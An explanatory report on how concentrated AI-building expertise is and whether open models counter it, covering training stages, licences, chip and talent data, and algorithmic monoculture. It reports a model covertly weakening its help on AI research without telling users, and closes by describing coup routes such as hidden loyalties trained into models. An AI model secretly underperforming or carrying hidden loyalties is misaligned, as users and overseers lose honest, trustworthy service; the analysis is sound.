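# Concentrated AI expertise and the case for open models

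## What is an open model, and what does it take to build and run one?

An open model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model that its developer publishes for others to download and run on their own machines. The essential part of the download is the weights, the numbers a model learns in training that determine how it behaves. Meta in the United States and Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI in China have released such models. The developer of a closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's GPT, keeps the weights, and everyone else uses the model through a service that the developer or a partner runs.

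Models called "open" vary in how much their developers release. An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download and run, whether or not the developer also publishes the training data and code. A fully open model also comes with its training code and either its training data or enough information to rebuild that data. Most well-known open models are open-weight but not fully open.

The knowledge needed to build the most capable models sits in a small number of companies, often called frontier labs, and some people see open models as a counterweight. *Open Language Models*, a guest lecture at Harvard by Nathan Lambert (2026), lists this among the main reasons people want open models, because they doubt that any one group can safely govern the technology. Lambert, who helped build the fully open OLMo models, also lists scientific progress, commercial self-interest and freedom. Whether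 a release spreads knowledge depends on what goes into making a model and how much of that a download contains.

### How a language model is made

Building a language model starts with collecting text. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling Model Card* (2026), the fact sheet for an open-weight model that the American start-up released in July, lists three sources that are typical of the field: the public internet, data from third parties, and synthetic data (material generated by software). Engineers then remove duplicates, filter out junk and decide how much of each kind of material to keep. The main skill is judging what to discard. This stage produces a dataset and the code that processed it. It is also the first point at which a model acquires built-in assumptions, because a filter for "quality" reflects someone's view of what good text looks like. Built-in assumptions are views of fact, value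 and priority that training puts into a model's behaviour, intentionally or not.

Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, comes next. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model reads a stretch of tokens and assigns a probability to every token that might follow. Training penalises it according to the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Averaged over N tokens, the penalty, or loss, is

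L = −(1/N) Σ log p(token *t* | all earlier tokens)

The penalty, or loss, is about 0.7 if the model gave the right token a probability of one half, and about 4.6 if it gave it one hundredth. After each batch of text, an algorithm adjusts every weight slightly to lower the loss, and the process repeats over trillions of tokens. This stage produces the weights, which engineers save at intervals as checkpoints, and the training code with all its settings. Inkling has 975 billion weights, but only 41 billion are active for any one token, because the network routes each token to a few of its specialised parts.

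Repeating a run of that size to find the right settings would be too expensive, so engineers train a series of small models, fit a curve that relates computing power to performance, and extrapolate. According to systems-analysis.ru's *Muse Spark (Meta AI)*, Meta did this for Muse Spark, and its small experiments indicated that a rebuilt recipe would match an earlier Meta model with less than a tenth of the training computation. That figure compares the two recipes by extrapolation rather than by testing finished models, and the method is reliable only if the curve continues to hold for larger runs.

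A pretrained model continues text, but it does not reliably answer questions, follow instructions or decline dangerous requests. It learns to do these things in post-training, the later training that shapes a model's skills, manner, values and refusals. Developers usually show the model examples of good answers, then let it produce its own, grade them, and adjust the weights to make highly graded answers more likely. People, another model or an automatic check can do the grading. This stage yields a new set of weights, along with the examples and grading rules used to produce them. Doing it well requires taste in judging what makes a good answer, and vigilance, because models often find ways to earn high grades without doing what the graders wanted. Some developers also use data from other models. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reported that Thinking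 Machines Lab used data from existing open models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, in Inkling's final training phase. Training one model on the outputs of another is called distillation. Training an existing model further, often done by an outsider with a narrower purpose, is usually called fine-tuning.

Testing produces evaluation results, which consist of scores on standard sets of problems and findings from people who try to make the model misbehave. Good testing takes some ingenuity. On one set of programming tasks, Thinking Machines Lab gave a zero to any attempt in which the model found the solution on the web. When testing for biological, chemical and cyber dangers, the lab also used versions of Inkling with the refusals suppressed, to estimate what the model could do for someone who had removed its safeguards.

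Someone then has to serve the model to users. At two bytes per weight, Inkling fills nearly two terabytes of memory, so it needs eight or sixteen high-end chips working together. A compressed version with about half a byte per weight needs 600 gigabytes. Serving software divides the model among the chips, groups requests from many users, and keeps the system running. Much of the work is tuning code to particular hardware, for modest gains. With Muse Spark Open, Meta released chip-level routines that ran up to almost four times faster than before, but Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) reports a 3% gain for the complete system on one AMD chip.

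### Written and tacit know-how

These stages require two kinds of expertise. Training expertise is knowing how to produce a capable model, and deployment expertise is knowing how to serve one reliably, cheaply and safely to many users. Each is partly written down and partly tacit, meaning that people can use the knowledge but would struggle to put it into writing.

A company can quickly publish written knowledge such as code, settings, papers and model cards, but tacit knowledge is harder to hand over. For example, if the loss suddenly jumps halfway through a pretraining run, the team can wait to see whether it recovers, go back to an earlier checkpoint, skip the data that seems to have caused the trouble, or reduce the size of each adjustment to the weights. A wrong choice wastes days on thousands of chips, and the finished weights contain no readable record of the decision. Experienced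 researchers also develop a feel for which small experiments to trust, because many tricks that help a small model do nothing for a large one.

Developers can write down some of the judgement that goes into training a model. When Meta released its OPT model in 2022, it also published the logbook of the training run, which Lambert lists among the resources that have mattered for research. But the logbook records what one team did with its own hardware and data, and a reader with different hardware has to work out which parts still apply. Even full documentation does not guarantee that someone can reproduce the model. The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, observes that developers themselves find it hard to replicate their own training reliably, though some of that difficulty comes from chance rather than a lack of skill.

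A developer survey in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that open models reach production 12 percentage points less often than closed ones. Mozilla attributes the gap to a lack of tools, but its figures suggest that cost matters too. When asked about challenges, 27% of respondents named infrastructure or computing costs, the most common answer, and 23% named the complexity of deployment, hosting or scaling.

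### Degrees of release

A developer can release any combination of what the stages produce. The table lists four common arrangements and what each lets an outsider do. Black-box access lets an outsider only send inputs to a model and read its outputs, while white-box access also lets them inspect and alter its weights and internal activity.

| Release | Run | Inspect | Change | Reproduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
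| Closed service | Only through the developer's or a partner's service, for as long as it lasts | Inputs and outputs (black-box access) | Only the instructions and material in each request | Nothing of the training |
| Closed service with fine-tuning | As above, plus a customised version on the provider's machines | Inputs and outputs, before and after fine-tuning | Behaviour, by the methods and within the rules the developer sets | The fine-tuning step, while the service lasts |
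| Open weights | On the outsider's own or rented machines, indefinitely | Weights and internal activity (white-box access) | Any weight, by fine-tuning or direct editing | Tests of the model, but not its training |
| Fully open | As with open weights | Also the training code, and the data or a detailed account of it | Also the recipe: alter the data or method and train again | In principle the whole process, with enough computing power |

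Some models fall between rows. NVIDIA, the chip company, publishes much but not all of the data behind its Nemotron models, which Lambert treats as the prime example of a spectrum. The second row depends heavily on the developer. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, points out that the developer of a closed model can forbid fine-tuning, or allow it and monitor how customers use it.

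The table also shows only what a release permits, which may be more than a given person has the resources to do. CSET notes that many who might benefit from open models lack the data to fine-tune them or the computing power to experiment at scale. A university group with Inkling's weights has white-box access in practice only if it can also get the chips to run the model.

### Why the open-source definition asks about data

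In October 2024 the Open Source Initiative published a definition of open-source AI. It carries over four freedoms from software: to use a system for any purpose without asking permission, to study it, to modify it, and to share it with or without changes. For ordinary software, the last three depend on access to the source code, the form in which a programmer would choose to make changes. A model has no exact equivalent, because nobody wrote the weights and reading them does not reveal how they were produced. The definition therefore requires the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and "data information".

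Data information means a description of the training data detailed enough for "a skilled person" to build a substantially equivalent system. It has to cover where the data came from and how the developer selected, labelled and filtered it. The developer must also list all training data that is publicly available or obtainable from third parties, including for a fee.

The main reason not to require the training data itself is legal. The Open Source Initiative's *Explaining the concept of Data information*, a defence of an earlier draft, gives the example of the Pile, the dataset behind the very open Pythia models. It went offline after an allegation of copyright infringement in the United States, though sharing it appears to be legal in Japan. A rule requiring the dataset would make Pythia open source in one country and not another, or take away that label years after release. Privacy law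 creates the same difficulty for medical records. For data that nobody may share, the Open Source Initiative's *THE open source ai definition 1.0*, a set of answers to common questions, asks for a description good enough for a hospital to assemble a dataset with the same structure from its own patients.

Critics hold that anything short of the full data sacrifices reproducibility, transparency and security. The Initiative replies that requiring the full data would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche of models trained only on open data, while closed developers went on training on everything else. In *The Open Source AI Definition is a step forward in defining openness in AI*, the think tank Open Future (2024) welcomed the definition but called the data question contentious. Both sides have a point, and which matters more depends on the purpose. A good description of the data is enough to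 build a similar model, but someone tracing one of a model's assumptions to its origin would need the data itself, to search for a particular document or count how often a contested opinion appears.

The phrase "a skilled person" also matters, because the Initiative explains it as someone with the current knowledge, experience and competence for the job. Under the definition, developers must therefore share the written part of training expertise, but users must already have the tacit part. In practice, few developers meet even that requirement. Mozilla reviewed sixteen notable open releases in August 2026, and none came with the data information that the definition requires.

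### Licences

Having a model's weights is not the same as having permission to use them. A permissive licence lets anyone use, modify, sell and redistribute a model, provided they keep the copyright notice. For example, the Chinese company Zhipu released GLM-5.2 in June 2026 under the MIT licence, which has long been used for software. A company of any size can build a business on the model without contacting Zhipu. Older permissive licences were written only for source code, so the Linux Foundation introduced one in 2025 that covers weights, data, code and documentation together. OpenMDW (2026), the project behind that licence, counted 48 groups of models released under it by August.

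A licence with a revenue limit is free for most people but restricts one line of business for large competitors. The clearest current example is the Moonshot AI licence for Kimi K3. A company that sells access to language models must sign a separate agreement before using Kimi K3 commercially if its revenue and that of its affiliates together exceed $20 million over any twelve months. Purely internal use is exempt. Simon Willison (2026) recalls in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* that the licence for Kimi K2 a year earlier was lighter, adding only a requirement that very large businesses display the model's name. The revenue limit gives the developer a way to claim a share of the money that hosting companies can earn from a model they paid nothing to train.

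Use restrictions concern what people do with a model rather than how much they earn. Muse Spark Open has a revenue limit and also binds its users to an acceptable-use policy. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, reads the licence as extending its conditions to the model's outputs, which leaves it unclear whether anyone can safely use those outputs to train another model. That matters for outsiders who hope to learn by distillation. Neither Kimi K3 nor Muse Spark Open meets the Open Source Initiative's standard, which allows use for any purpose without permission.

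It is uncertain how much these conditions affect what people do. Courts have not tested most of them, and Lambert reports that almost nobody obeys the rules about displaying a model's name. The conditions presumably constrain established companies with lawyers the most and anyone who intends harm the least.

### The claim

The case for open models as a counterweight to concentrated expertise makes three claims about people outside the frontier labs. The first is that open models let more people understand AI, because outsiders can study how a capable model works, learn how to make one, and find the assumptions that training built into it. The second is that open models let more people adapt AI, so that a hospital, a government or a speaker of a neglected language can change what a model does, and perhaps what it values, without the developer's consent. The third and most ambitious is that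 open models let more people govern AI, by giving people other than the developers a real say in which models their institutions rely on, what rules those models follow, and who checks that they follow them.

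## How concentrated is the expertise?

Thinking Machines Lab, the start-up behind Inkling, wrote in its 2025 founding statement that knowledge of how to train frontier systems is "concentrated within the top research labs", and that this limits both public debate about AI and people's ability to use it well. The founders gave no figures, and they had a commercial reason to make the point, since they planned to build AI that customers could adapt themselves.

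Researchers can measure know-how, especially tacit know-how, only indirectly, by counting things that should accompany it, such as large models built, chips owned, papers published and people employed. These measures don't all agree, and the differences help show which part of the expertise is scarce.

### Who builds the large models

Universities used to build most of the large models. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) examined 650 notable models, defined as those that were highly cited, historically important or the best of their time at some task. Among the quarter that used the most computing power compared with other models of the same period, academic labs built about 65% in the early 2010s and about 10% in the early 2020s. By 2022, industry-only teams built about 81%. Later writers often date the fall from 2012 to 2023, but the paper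 gives only the approximate periods.

The gap between industry and academia was widest for large models, the kind that now matters most. Of 23 models with more than a billion parameters (weights) released in 2022, industry labs alone produced 16 and academic institutions alone produced one. The largest self-supervised model from an academic-led team was trained on protein sequences using a US national laboratory's supercomputers. It used less than 1% of the computing power used for industry's largest self-supervised model.

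Stanford HAI's annual survey of the field, the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), has the newest count. It lists 95 notable models for 2025, and companies produced 87 of them (91.6%). Collaborations between companies and universities produced five, and academia alone produced one. OpenAI (19), Google (12) and Alibaba (11) accounted for 42 of the 95. In an earlier Stanford HAI count, for 2023, academia produced 15 notable models and industry produced 51.

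This measure covers all notable models, while the one that fell from 65% to 10% covers only the largest. Its figures are also provisional. The printed chapter lists 50 models for the United States and 30 for China, while Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), the web version, lists 59 and 35. Citations are one test of notability and take time to build up, so a few more academic models from 2025 may yet qualify, though it would take many to change the overall result.

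### Who has the chips

A university might have people who know how to train a large model but lack the machines. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) covers 500 AI supercomputers from 2019 to 2025, using data mainly from company announcements and existing lists. Each system had at least 1% of the leading system's performance when it began operating. Companies owned about 40% of the total performance in 2019 and about 80% in 2025. In March 2025, the United States hosted roughly 75% of the total and China 15%. The hardware for xAI's Colossus, then the leading system, cost an estimated $7 billion, while the most expensive government machines cost about $600 million each.

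The dataset covers only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, because many owners disclose little. Pilz and colleagues believe the overall distribution is still broadly representative. The omissions probably understate companies' share, since Google, one of the largest owners, discloses very little about where it installs the chips it designs for itself.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, gets at ownership by following chip purchases instead. It estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone holds about a quarter of everything sold since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*

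OpenAI and Anthropic have training expertise but own very little hardware and rent most of what they use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) therefore estimates how many chips five frontier labs were using in December 2025, measured in Nvidia H100 equivalents. The central estimates are 1.7 million for OpenAI, 1.6 million for Google DeepMind, 1.2 million for Anthropic, 1.0 million for Meta's lab and 0.6 million for SpaceXAI, with wide margins of error. These add up to about 6.1 million, a little over a third of the 17.1 million that Stanford HAI reports worldwide.

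Epoch AI points out that most AI chips were used for something other than frontier labs' work, though it thinks the labs may take a much larger share within a few years. An outsider could in principle rent some of the other chips, but Pilz and colleagues note that renting more than a few thousand, even briefly, can cost more than academic researchers can afford.

### Who publishes, and what the labs withhold

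Counting papers gives almost the opposite result. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used keywords to find papers about foundation models (large general-purpose models) among 34,828 accepted at eight leading conferences between 2022 and 2024, and added some rejected papers for comparison. Of the resulting 6,517 papers, 4,851 had a senior author in academia and 1,425 had one in industry. Google and Microsoft published more than any other single institution, but the data included 611 academic institutions. *Towards Industrial Convergence* (Houssard, 2025) likewise found that purely academic work dominated a sample of about 9,250 AI papers with published code, although teams mixing academics and company researchers had more success and tended to choose questions closer to industry's.

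Academics know a great deal about AI, but most of the papers that Hao and colleagues collected are about using or adapting existing models. Only 13.3% concern pretraining, compared with 36.1% for post-training and 48.7% for inference, which means running a finished model. The median paper used four graphics processors (GPUs), the chips on which most AI runs, and few people learn to manage a training run across 100,000 chips from work at that scale.

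The hardware figures are weak, since only 16.5% of the papers state how many GPUs the authors used. When a published number could be compared with a survey answer, 46% of authors said they had used more GPUs than the paper stated, often because some experiments were not published. Groups with more computing power also tended to receive more citations, but Hao and colleagues acknowledge that reputation and institutional resources may explain part of that link.

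Paper counts also miss the large amount of knowledge that labs don't publish. Developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without training code, and only four with code under an open-source licence, according to Stanford HAI. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the number of weights, dataset size or training time for several of their largest models. The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates major developers on what they disclose, fell from 58 to 40, according to a Fudan University commentary on the Stanford report. A reader of the open literature in 2026 can learn how transformers work and how to fine-tune one, but not how the leading labs trained their latest models.

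### Where the researchers work

In an article on Google DeepMind's staff losses, Fortune (2026) reported that "a relatively small group" of people has the experience to train and improve frontier models. No public register gives the group's size. The available figures cover AI researchers more broadly and show them moving towards companies. In Stanford's data, 40.9% of new AI PhDs went to industry and 41.6% to academia in 2011. By 2022, 70.7% went to industry and 20% to academia.

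Those figures come from *AI加速了科学，也在掏空大学* ("AI has sped up science and is hollowing out universities"), by the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿 (2026). The article also describes a working paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research that followed about 42,000 American AI researchers. Those under 40 were about six times as likely to leave a university as older colleagues, and about 70% of people who moved to a company were still at one five years later. Annual pay for the top 1% of AI researchers rose from $595,000 to $1.94 million in industry and from $301,000 to $392,000 in universities.

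Joey Gonzalez, a computer scientist at Berkeley, says professors used to spend time in industry and bring what they had learned back to the classroom. He now expects that most colleagues who take leave to join AI labs will stay there, Zhang (张) reports in *美国顶尖教授批量离校加入OpenAI、Anthropic等AI巨头* ("Top US professors leave in droves for OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI giants"). The departures also affect open models directly. Sanmi Koyejo, who left Stanford for Meta in 2026, had supervised the student who developed the open model Marin 32B.

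### The 88% figure for enterprise use

Deployment expertise is harder to measure, and advocates of open models often rely on one number. According to the World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI* (2026), three providers account for roughly 88% of American enterprises' use of language models through APIs, the interfaces by which one company's software calls another's model. The article's author works for Reflection, an AI company that signed a July 2026 open letter supporting American open-weight models.

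*2025: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise* (Tully, Redfern and colleagues, 2025), a report from the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures, estimated that Anthropic had 40% of the market, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. Menlo discloses in the report that it is an investor in Anthropic, so it has an interest in finding that Anthropic leads. It has less obvious reason to inflate the combined share of all three.

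Over three weeks in November 2025, an independent research firm helped Menlo survey 495 decision-makers at US companies that were actively using AI. Respondents reported what share of their AI work ran on each model. Menlo weighted the answers by the size of each operation and checked them against published financial results where it could. The table shows the results alongside Menlo's earlier figures.

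| Provider | 2023 | Mid-2025 | Late 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 12% | 32% | 40% |
| OpenAI | 50% | 25% | 27% |
| Google | 7% | 20% | 21% |
| All three | 69% | 77% | 88% |

The columns are not strictly comparable. Menlo Ventures (2025) defined market share in its mid-year edition as use, "not spend", whereas the late-2025 figures approximate dollars spent. Open-weight models are usually cheaper, so their share of spending tends to be lower than their share of use. If a company sent half its work to a closed model and half to an open one at a fifth of the price, the open model would account for 50% of use but 17% of spending. A company that runs downloaded weights on its own machines may not pay for an API. The estimate also excludes consumers and every company outside the United States, and it is now a year old.

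With those limits, the 88% figure is reasonable evidence that large American companies buy most of their AI from three suppliers, but weaker evidence that only those three know how to serve a model. Tully and colleagues describe specialist firms such as Fireworks, Baseten and Together that serve open-weight models, in some cases at more than twice the usual speed, using hand-written code for the chips. Buyers also have some freedom to switch suppliers, since OpenAI lost nearly half its share in two years. Expertise in deploying models seems to have spread further than expertise in training frontier models.

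### Why the concentration persists

These measures are connected because a company with more computing power can run more experiments, most of which are meant to show what works, not to produce a model for sale. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its computing power in 2025 about evenly between serving users and research and development. In 2024, most of the research share went to experiments rather than final training runs. Outsiders can see the finished model but not the failed attempts that shaped it.

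A lab builds tacit know-how as its people learn from those attempts. Besiroglu and colleagues observe that running large clusters is a specialty that needs dedicated staff, and that such staff are rare at universities, where PhD students often work alone or in small teams.

Expertise then attracts more of the money, chips and staff that produced it. Pilz and colleagues and *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (Marciniak, 2026) both describe a cycle in which better models attract customers, whose payments help finance the next round of chips. Investors respond to the same success. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to computing power for 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. Computing power also attracts staff, as does pay. In Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026), top researchers said they care deeply about access to computing power and influence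 over what gets built. Anca Dragan, a Berkeley professor, said she joined DeepMind for the data, computing power and budget needed for frontier safety research.

The loop favours organisations already inside it, but they can still change rank or drop out. Meta had about a million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, yet its Llama models had fallen behind the frontier that year. Anthropic overtook OpenAI in Menlo's estimates with less computing power. Chips give organisations the chance to learn, but some evidently learn more from them than others.

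### What works against it

Employees who leave a lab take knowledge with them. *Pathways to AGI* (2026), a study of the people and organisations behind the leading models, treats these moves as a way knowledge spreads and traces nearly every significant frontier model through OpenAI, which had itself recruited heavily from Google Brain. It calls the network "small and dense", and many moves stay inside it. In June 2026, for example, Noam Shazeer, a co-leader of Google's Gemini models, left for OpenAI, and John Jumper of AlphaFold, the protein-structure system, left for Anthropic (Southern, 2026, *Google Loses Two Top AI Researchers To OpenAI & Anthropic*). Such moves make it harder for one lab to keep a secret from the others but do little to spread knowledge to universities or public agencies. Employers can also delay them. Fortune (2025) reported that DeepMind was enforcing clauses that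 barred some researchers from joining a rival for six to twelve months, on full pay.

Some of those who leave start new labs. The founding team of Thinking Machines Lab included people who had worked on ChatGPT, Character.ai and the Mistral models, and within about a year and a half the lab had released Inkling, a large open-weight model. This supports the founders' claim in that they could build Inkling quickly because they had already acquired the expertise inside leading companies. It also qualifies the claim, because they were able to take that expertise with them and promised to publish papers and code.

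Published research can also help a modestly funded team make up for some missing computing power. OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, a fully open model from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, has nearly 90 times fewer weights than xAI's Grok 4. Stanford HAI reports that it achieves comparable results on several benchmarks, and credits careful pruning and selection of the training data. But OLMo trailed on AIME 2025, a set of competition mathematics problems, where it scored 78.1% and the other models in Stanford's chart all scored above 91%.

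China is the largest exception to the idea that a few American companies hold the expertise. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and others produced almost a third of the notable models of 2025, and the best Chinese model was only 2.7 percentage points behind the best American one in March 2026, according to Quartz. China's growing share of top researchers is part of the reason. According to The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds*, researchers at the think tank Carnegie China found that 40.6% of the world's top AI researchers worked in China in 2025, up from 27.1% three years earlier, while the American share fell from 46.4% to 34.2%. The study, Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, concludes that the two countries are extending their lead over everyone else. Training expertise is therefore less concentrated in the United States than it was,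 but in both countries it is still mainly in companies, and most other countries have little of it.

### When a model holds the expertise

All of these measures are based on the assumption that expertise belongs to people, which is becoming less true as AI systems take over more of the work of AI research. Some researchers told Axios that they see limited time left to earn a premium for their skills, because AI may soon do much of the work of improving models.

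The most direct test so far is of "research taste", the judgement about which problems and experiments are worth pursuing and what to conclude from the results. This is close to what experienced staff at the leading labs are supposed to have and outsiders to lack. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured the experimental part of it with eight new research tasks, including selecting pretraining data, fine-tuning, and making a model resist hostile prompts. A "Researcher", either a person or the model under test, proposed each experiment in words. A separate AI coding agent, the same in every run, wrote the code, ran it and reported back, which kept programming skill from being mistaken for good judgement. Each attempt was limited to 40 hours of computation on one H100 chip and 120 hours overall.

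Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. At least two attempted each task, without AI help in designing or interpreting experiments, and the best human attempt became the baseline. The main measure is a compute multiplier:

M = (computing time the expert needed to reach score *s*) / (computing time the model needed to reach score *s*)

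Here *s* is the final score of whichever attempt did worse. If the expert finished a 40-hour run at some score and the model reached that score in 20 hours, M is 2. The best of the 20 models tested, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, had an average multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. An attempt with it cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert, including salary. The multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, and doubled every 14 months before that.

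The rapid trend applies to how quickly models reach a good result. The quality of their final results has doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. The tasks also gave quick, clear scores, which frontier research often does not. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the multipliers of the two models they retested fell by about half, though the drop was not statistically significant with so few tasks. Models were worse than the strongest experts at telling a real improvement from chance, because they rarely repeated an experiment to see how much the result varied. TasteVal does not test the choice of problem, which may be the most important part of taste.

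Another AI system sorted 540 of the models' submissions by originality and found none with a component new to the literature. None of the experts' submissions had one either, so the result is limited evidence of a gap between models and people. Most of the experts and most of the better model runs combined known methods in sensible ways. Much everyday research expertise may consist of doing this, and a model that can do it has in its weights a skill that used to take years in a well-equipped lab to learn.

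Whether this spreads expertise or concentrates it depends on who can use the model. A small team that can pay for Opus 5.5 now has access to some of the judgement it could not hire, but it has no means to study how the model makes its decisions, and its access lasts only as long as Anthropic offers the service. The Chinese models in the test, including the open-weight Kimi K2.5 and Kimi K3, did not count as frontier models of their time.

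Labs may also keep their best research models to themselves. In interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half of the 20 researchers who gave a clear answer expected labs to do so, and only 20% expected public release. Some described a middle course in which a company sells a weaker version and uses the full one internally. Others thought that commercial pressure, leaks and boasting would spread the capabilities beyond the labs. If labs do withhold these models, hiring their former employees would no longer be enough to acquire the labs' expertise, because part of it would be in weights that nobody outside had seen.

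Even after a public release, groups with more computing power would benefit more, because research taste, as Jaffe and Sherburn define it, multiplies computing power. An excellent model would help a university group with four GPUs waste fewer of its experiments, but a lab with a million chips would get the same improvement across far more experiments.

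## What is dangerous about concentrated expertise, and what is said in its favour?

Critics of concentration in AI say the field lacks the kind of protections that aviation has. Two companies make most of the world's large airliners, and few passengers worry about it. Public agencies employ engineers who can check the companies' work, and crash investigators publish their findings. The critics describe four dangers of concentration in AI, each with its own premises and causes.

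### Outsiders cannot check the experts

Governments, courts and customers have to act on claims about AI, such as that a model is safe to release. Most people who can judge those claims work for the developers, who stand to gain or lose money from the verdict. If that is right, outsiders cannot tell a sound claim from a self-serving one, even when the developer is honest.

Anthropic provided an example when it released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that the company had disclosed, in one paragraph of the model's 319-page safety document, that Fable would give deliberately weakened help with cutting-edge AI development without telling the user. Anthropic estimated this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Researchers objected loudly, and within about a day the company apologised and said it would make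 the restriction visible.

The critics learned of the restriction from Anthropic itself. Without that disclosure, outsiders might have taken a long time to notice, because users would have struggled to tell a weakened answer from an ordinary bad one. Jeremy Howard of the research group fast.ai also complained that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same. Konwinski's main objection, in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, was that the company assumed the decision was its to make.

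The weakest premise is that the experts must work for developers. Governments can hire their own, and both the American and British governments had specialists testing Fable's safeguards. But public bodies struggle to match the companies' pay, and they can test a closed model only with the access its developer grants. Lambert raises this problem of access in Interconnects' *Why I build open language models* and argues that open models let regulators examine a system directly.

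### The same errors everywhere

If every employer in a city screens applicants with the same model, an applicant it wrongly rejects will be rejected everywhere in the city. Researchers call this shared reliance algorithmic monoculture, after the farming practice of planting a single crop. The usual worry is that an unexpected shock will make the shared algorithm fail everywhere at once. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proves that monoculture can do harm even without such a shock.

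In the model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool, and the firm that goes first is chosen at random. Each firm ranks the candidates using either its own judgement (H) or an algorithm (A) that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. U(H) is the expected quality of the first firm's hire when it uses its own judgement. U(A,H) is the expected quality of the second firm's hire when the first firm used the algorithm and the second used its own judgement. The other combinations are defined the same way.

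Now suppose the algorithm is just accurate enough that a firm whose rival uses it would do equally well either way:

U(A) + U(A,A) = U(H) + U(A,H)

The left side is also the combined quality of the two hires when both firms use the algorithm. If both relied on their own judgement, the total would be U(H) + U(H,H). A less accurate rival leaves better candidates behind, so U(H,H) is greater than U(A,H) and this total is higher. If the algorithm improves very slightly, both firms will strictly prefer it, but together they will still hire worse people than they did without it.

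The proof assumes that a more accurate rival leaves worse candidates behind, and that when two independent rankings disagree about the best candidate, each ranking's first choice is better on average than its second. The result also covers only a limited range of accuracy, since the benefit of a nearly perfect algorithm would outweigh the loss.

*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) examines how often every system fails the same individual. It divides the share of people whom every system fails by the share expected if the systems failed independently. For example, if three systems each failed 10% of people independently, all three would fail 0.1% of people. If all three actually failed the same 2% of people, the ratio would be 20.

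On three datasets, systems that shared training data reliably failed the same people more often. Sharing a foundation model had mixed effects, depending on how developers adapted it. Training a small classifier on top of an unchanged model led to more uniform failures than fine-tuning the model itself. This gives some support to letting users adapt models, though the experiments used CLIP and RoBERTa, which are far smaller than current systems.

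Raghavan has since defended monoculture against some of its critics in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026). Hedden and Raghavan point out that if the number of jobs is fixed, a shared algorithm changes who is jobless but not how many people are. They add that discrimination may be easier to find and remove when every outcome follows from a single ranking. They accept that several independent algorithms can choose better than one of equal accuracy, but suggest that firms could combine many algorithms into one shared system, if that proves practical. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) also finds no grave risk to overall welfare in the hiring markets it models.

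These replies work best for jobs and other things in fixed supply. When doctors consult a model about a diagnosis and it misreads one patient's symptoms, no other patient benefits, and an error shared by many doctors harms more patients.

Adding more developers helps less than one might expect, because their models often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, this happened about 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. Among 349 openly available models on another, it happened 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Agreement was higher between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI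 Oversight* (2025) likewise found that models' mistakes grew more similar as the models became more capable.

Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 employers that each picked a language model at random and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with about 0.3% if the employers had chosen independently. Some of the agreement among employers may be justified, since they were all filling the same job and some applicants were presumably unsuitable for it.

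Buyers can deliberately choose a more varied set of models. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) estimated how similarly 38 models produce text by measuring how well their answers to the same prompts compressed together. When groups of five models answered by majority vote, groups chosen to be dissimilar on this measure gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers than equally capable groups. The gain is modest, and buyers could not have identified the right groups by counting suppliers.

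### Taking and keeping power

People who seize a state unlawfully have always needed help from soldiers, officials and technicians, some of whom may refuse. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could remove this protection by doing the helpers' work. The argument holds only if AI systems can replace most of those people and a small group controls the systems.

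"AI-Enabled Coups" describes three ways a small group could use AI to seize power. A head of state or company could fill an institution with AI systems that are openly loyal to one person. Insiders at a developer could train a hidden loyalty into models that an army or government later adopts. Or a few people could have exclusive use of systems far better than anyone else's at strategy, weapons design or hacking. Hidden loyalties depend most directly on concentrated expertise, because it takes skill to conceal one and comparable skill to find it.

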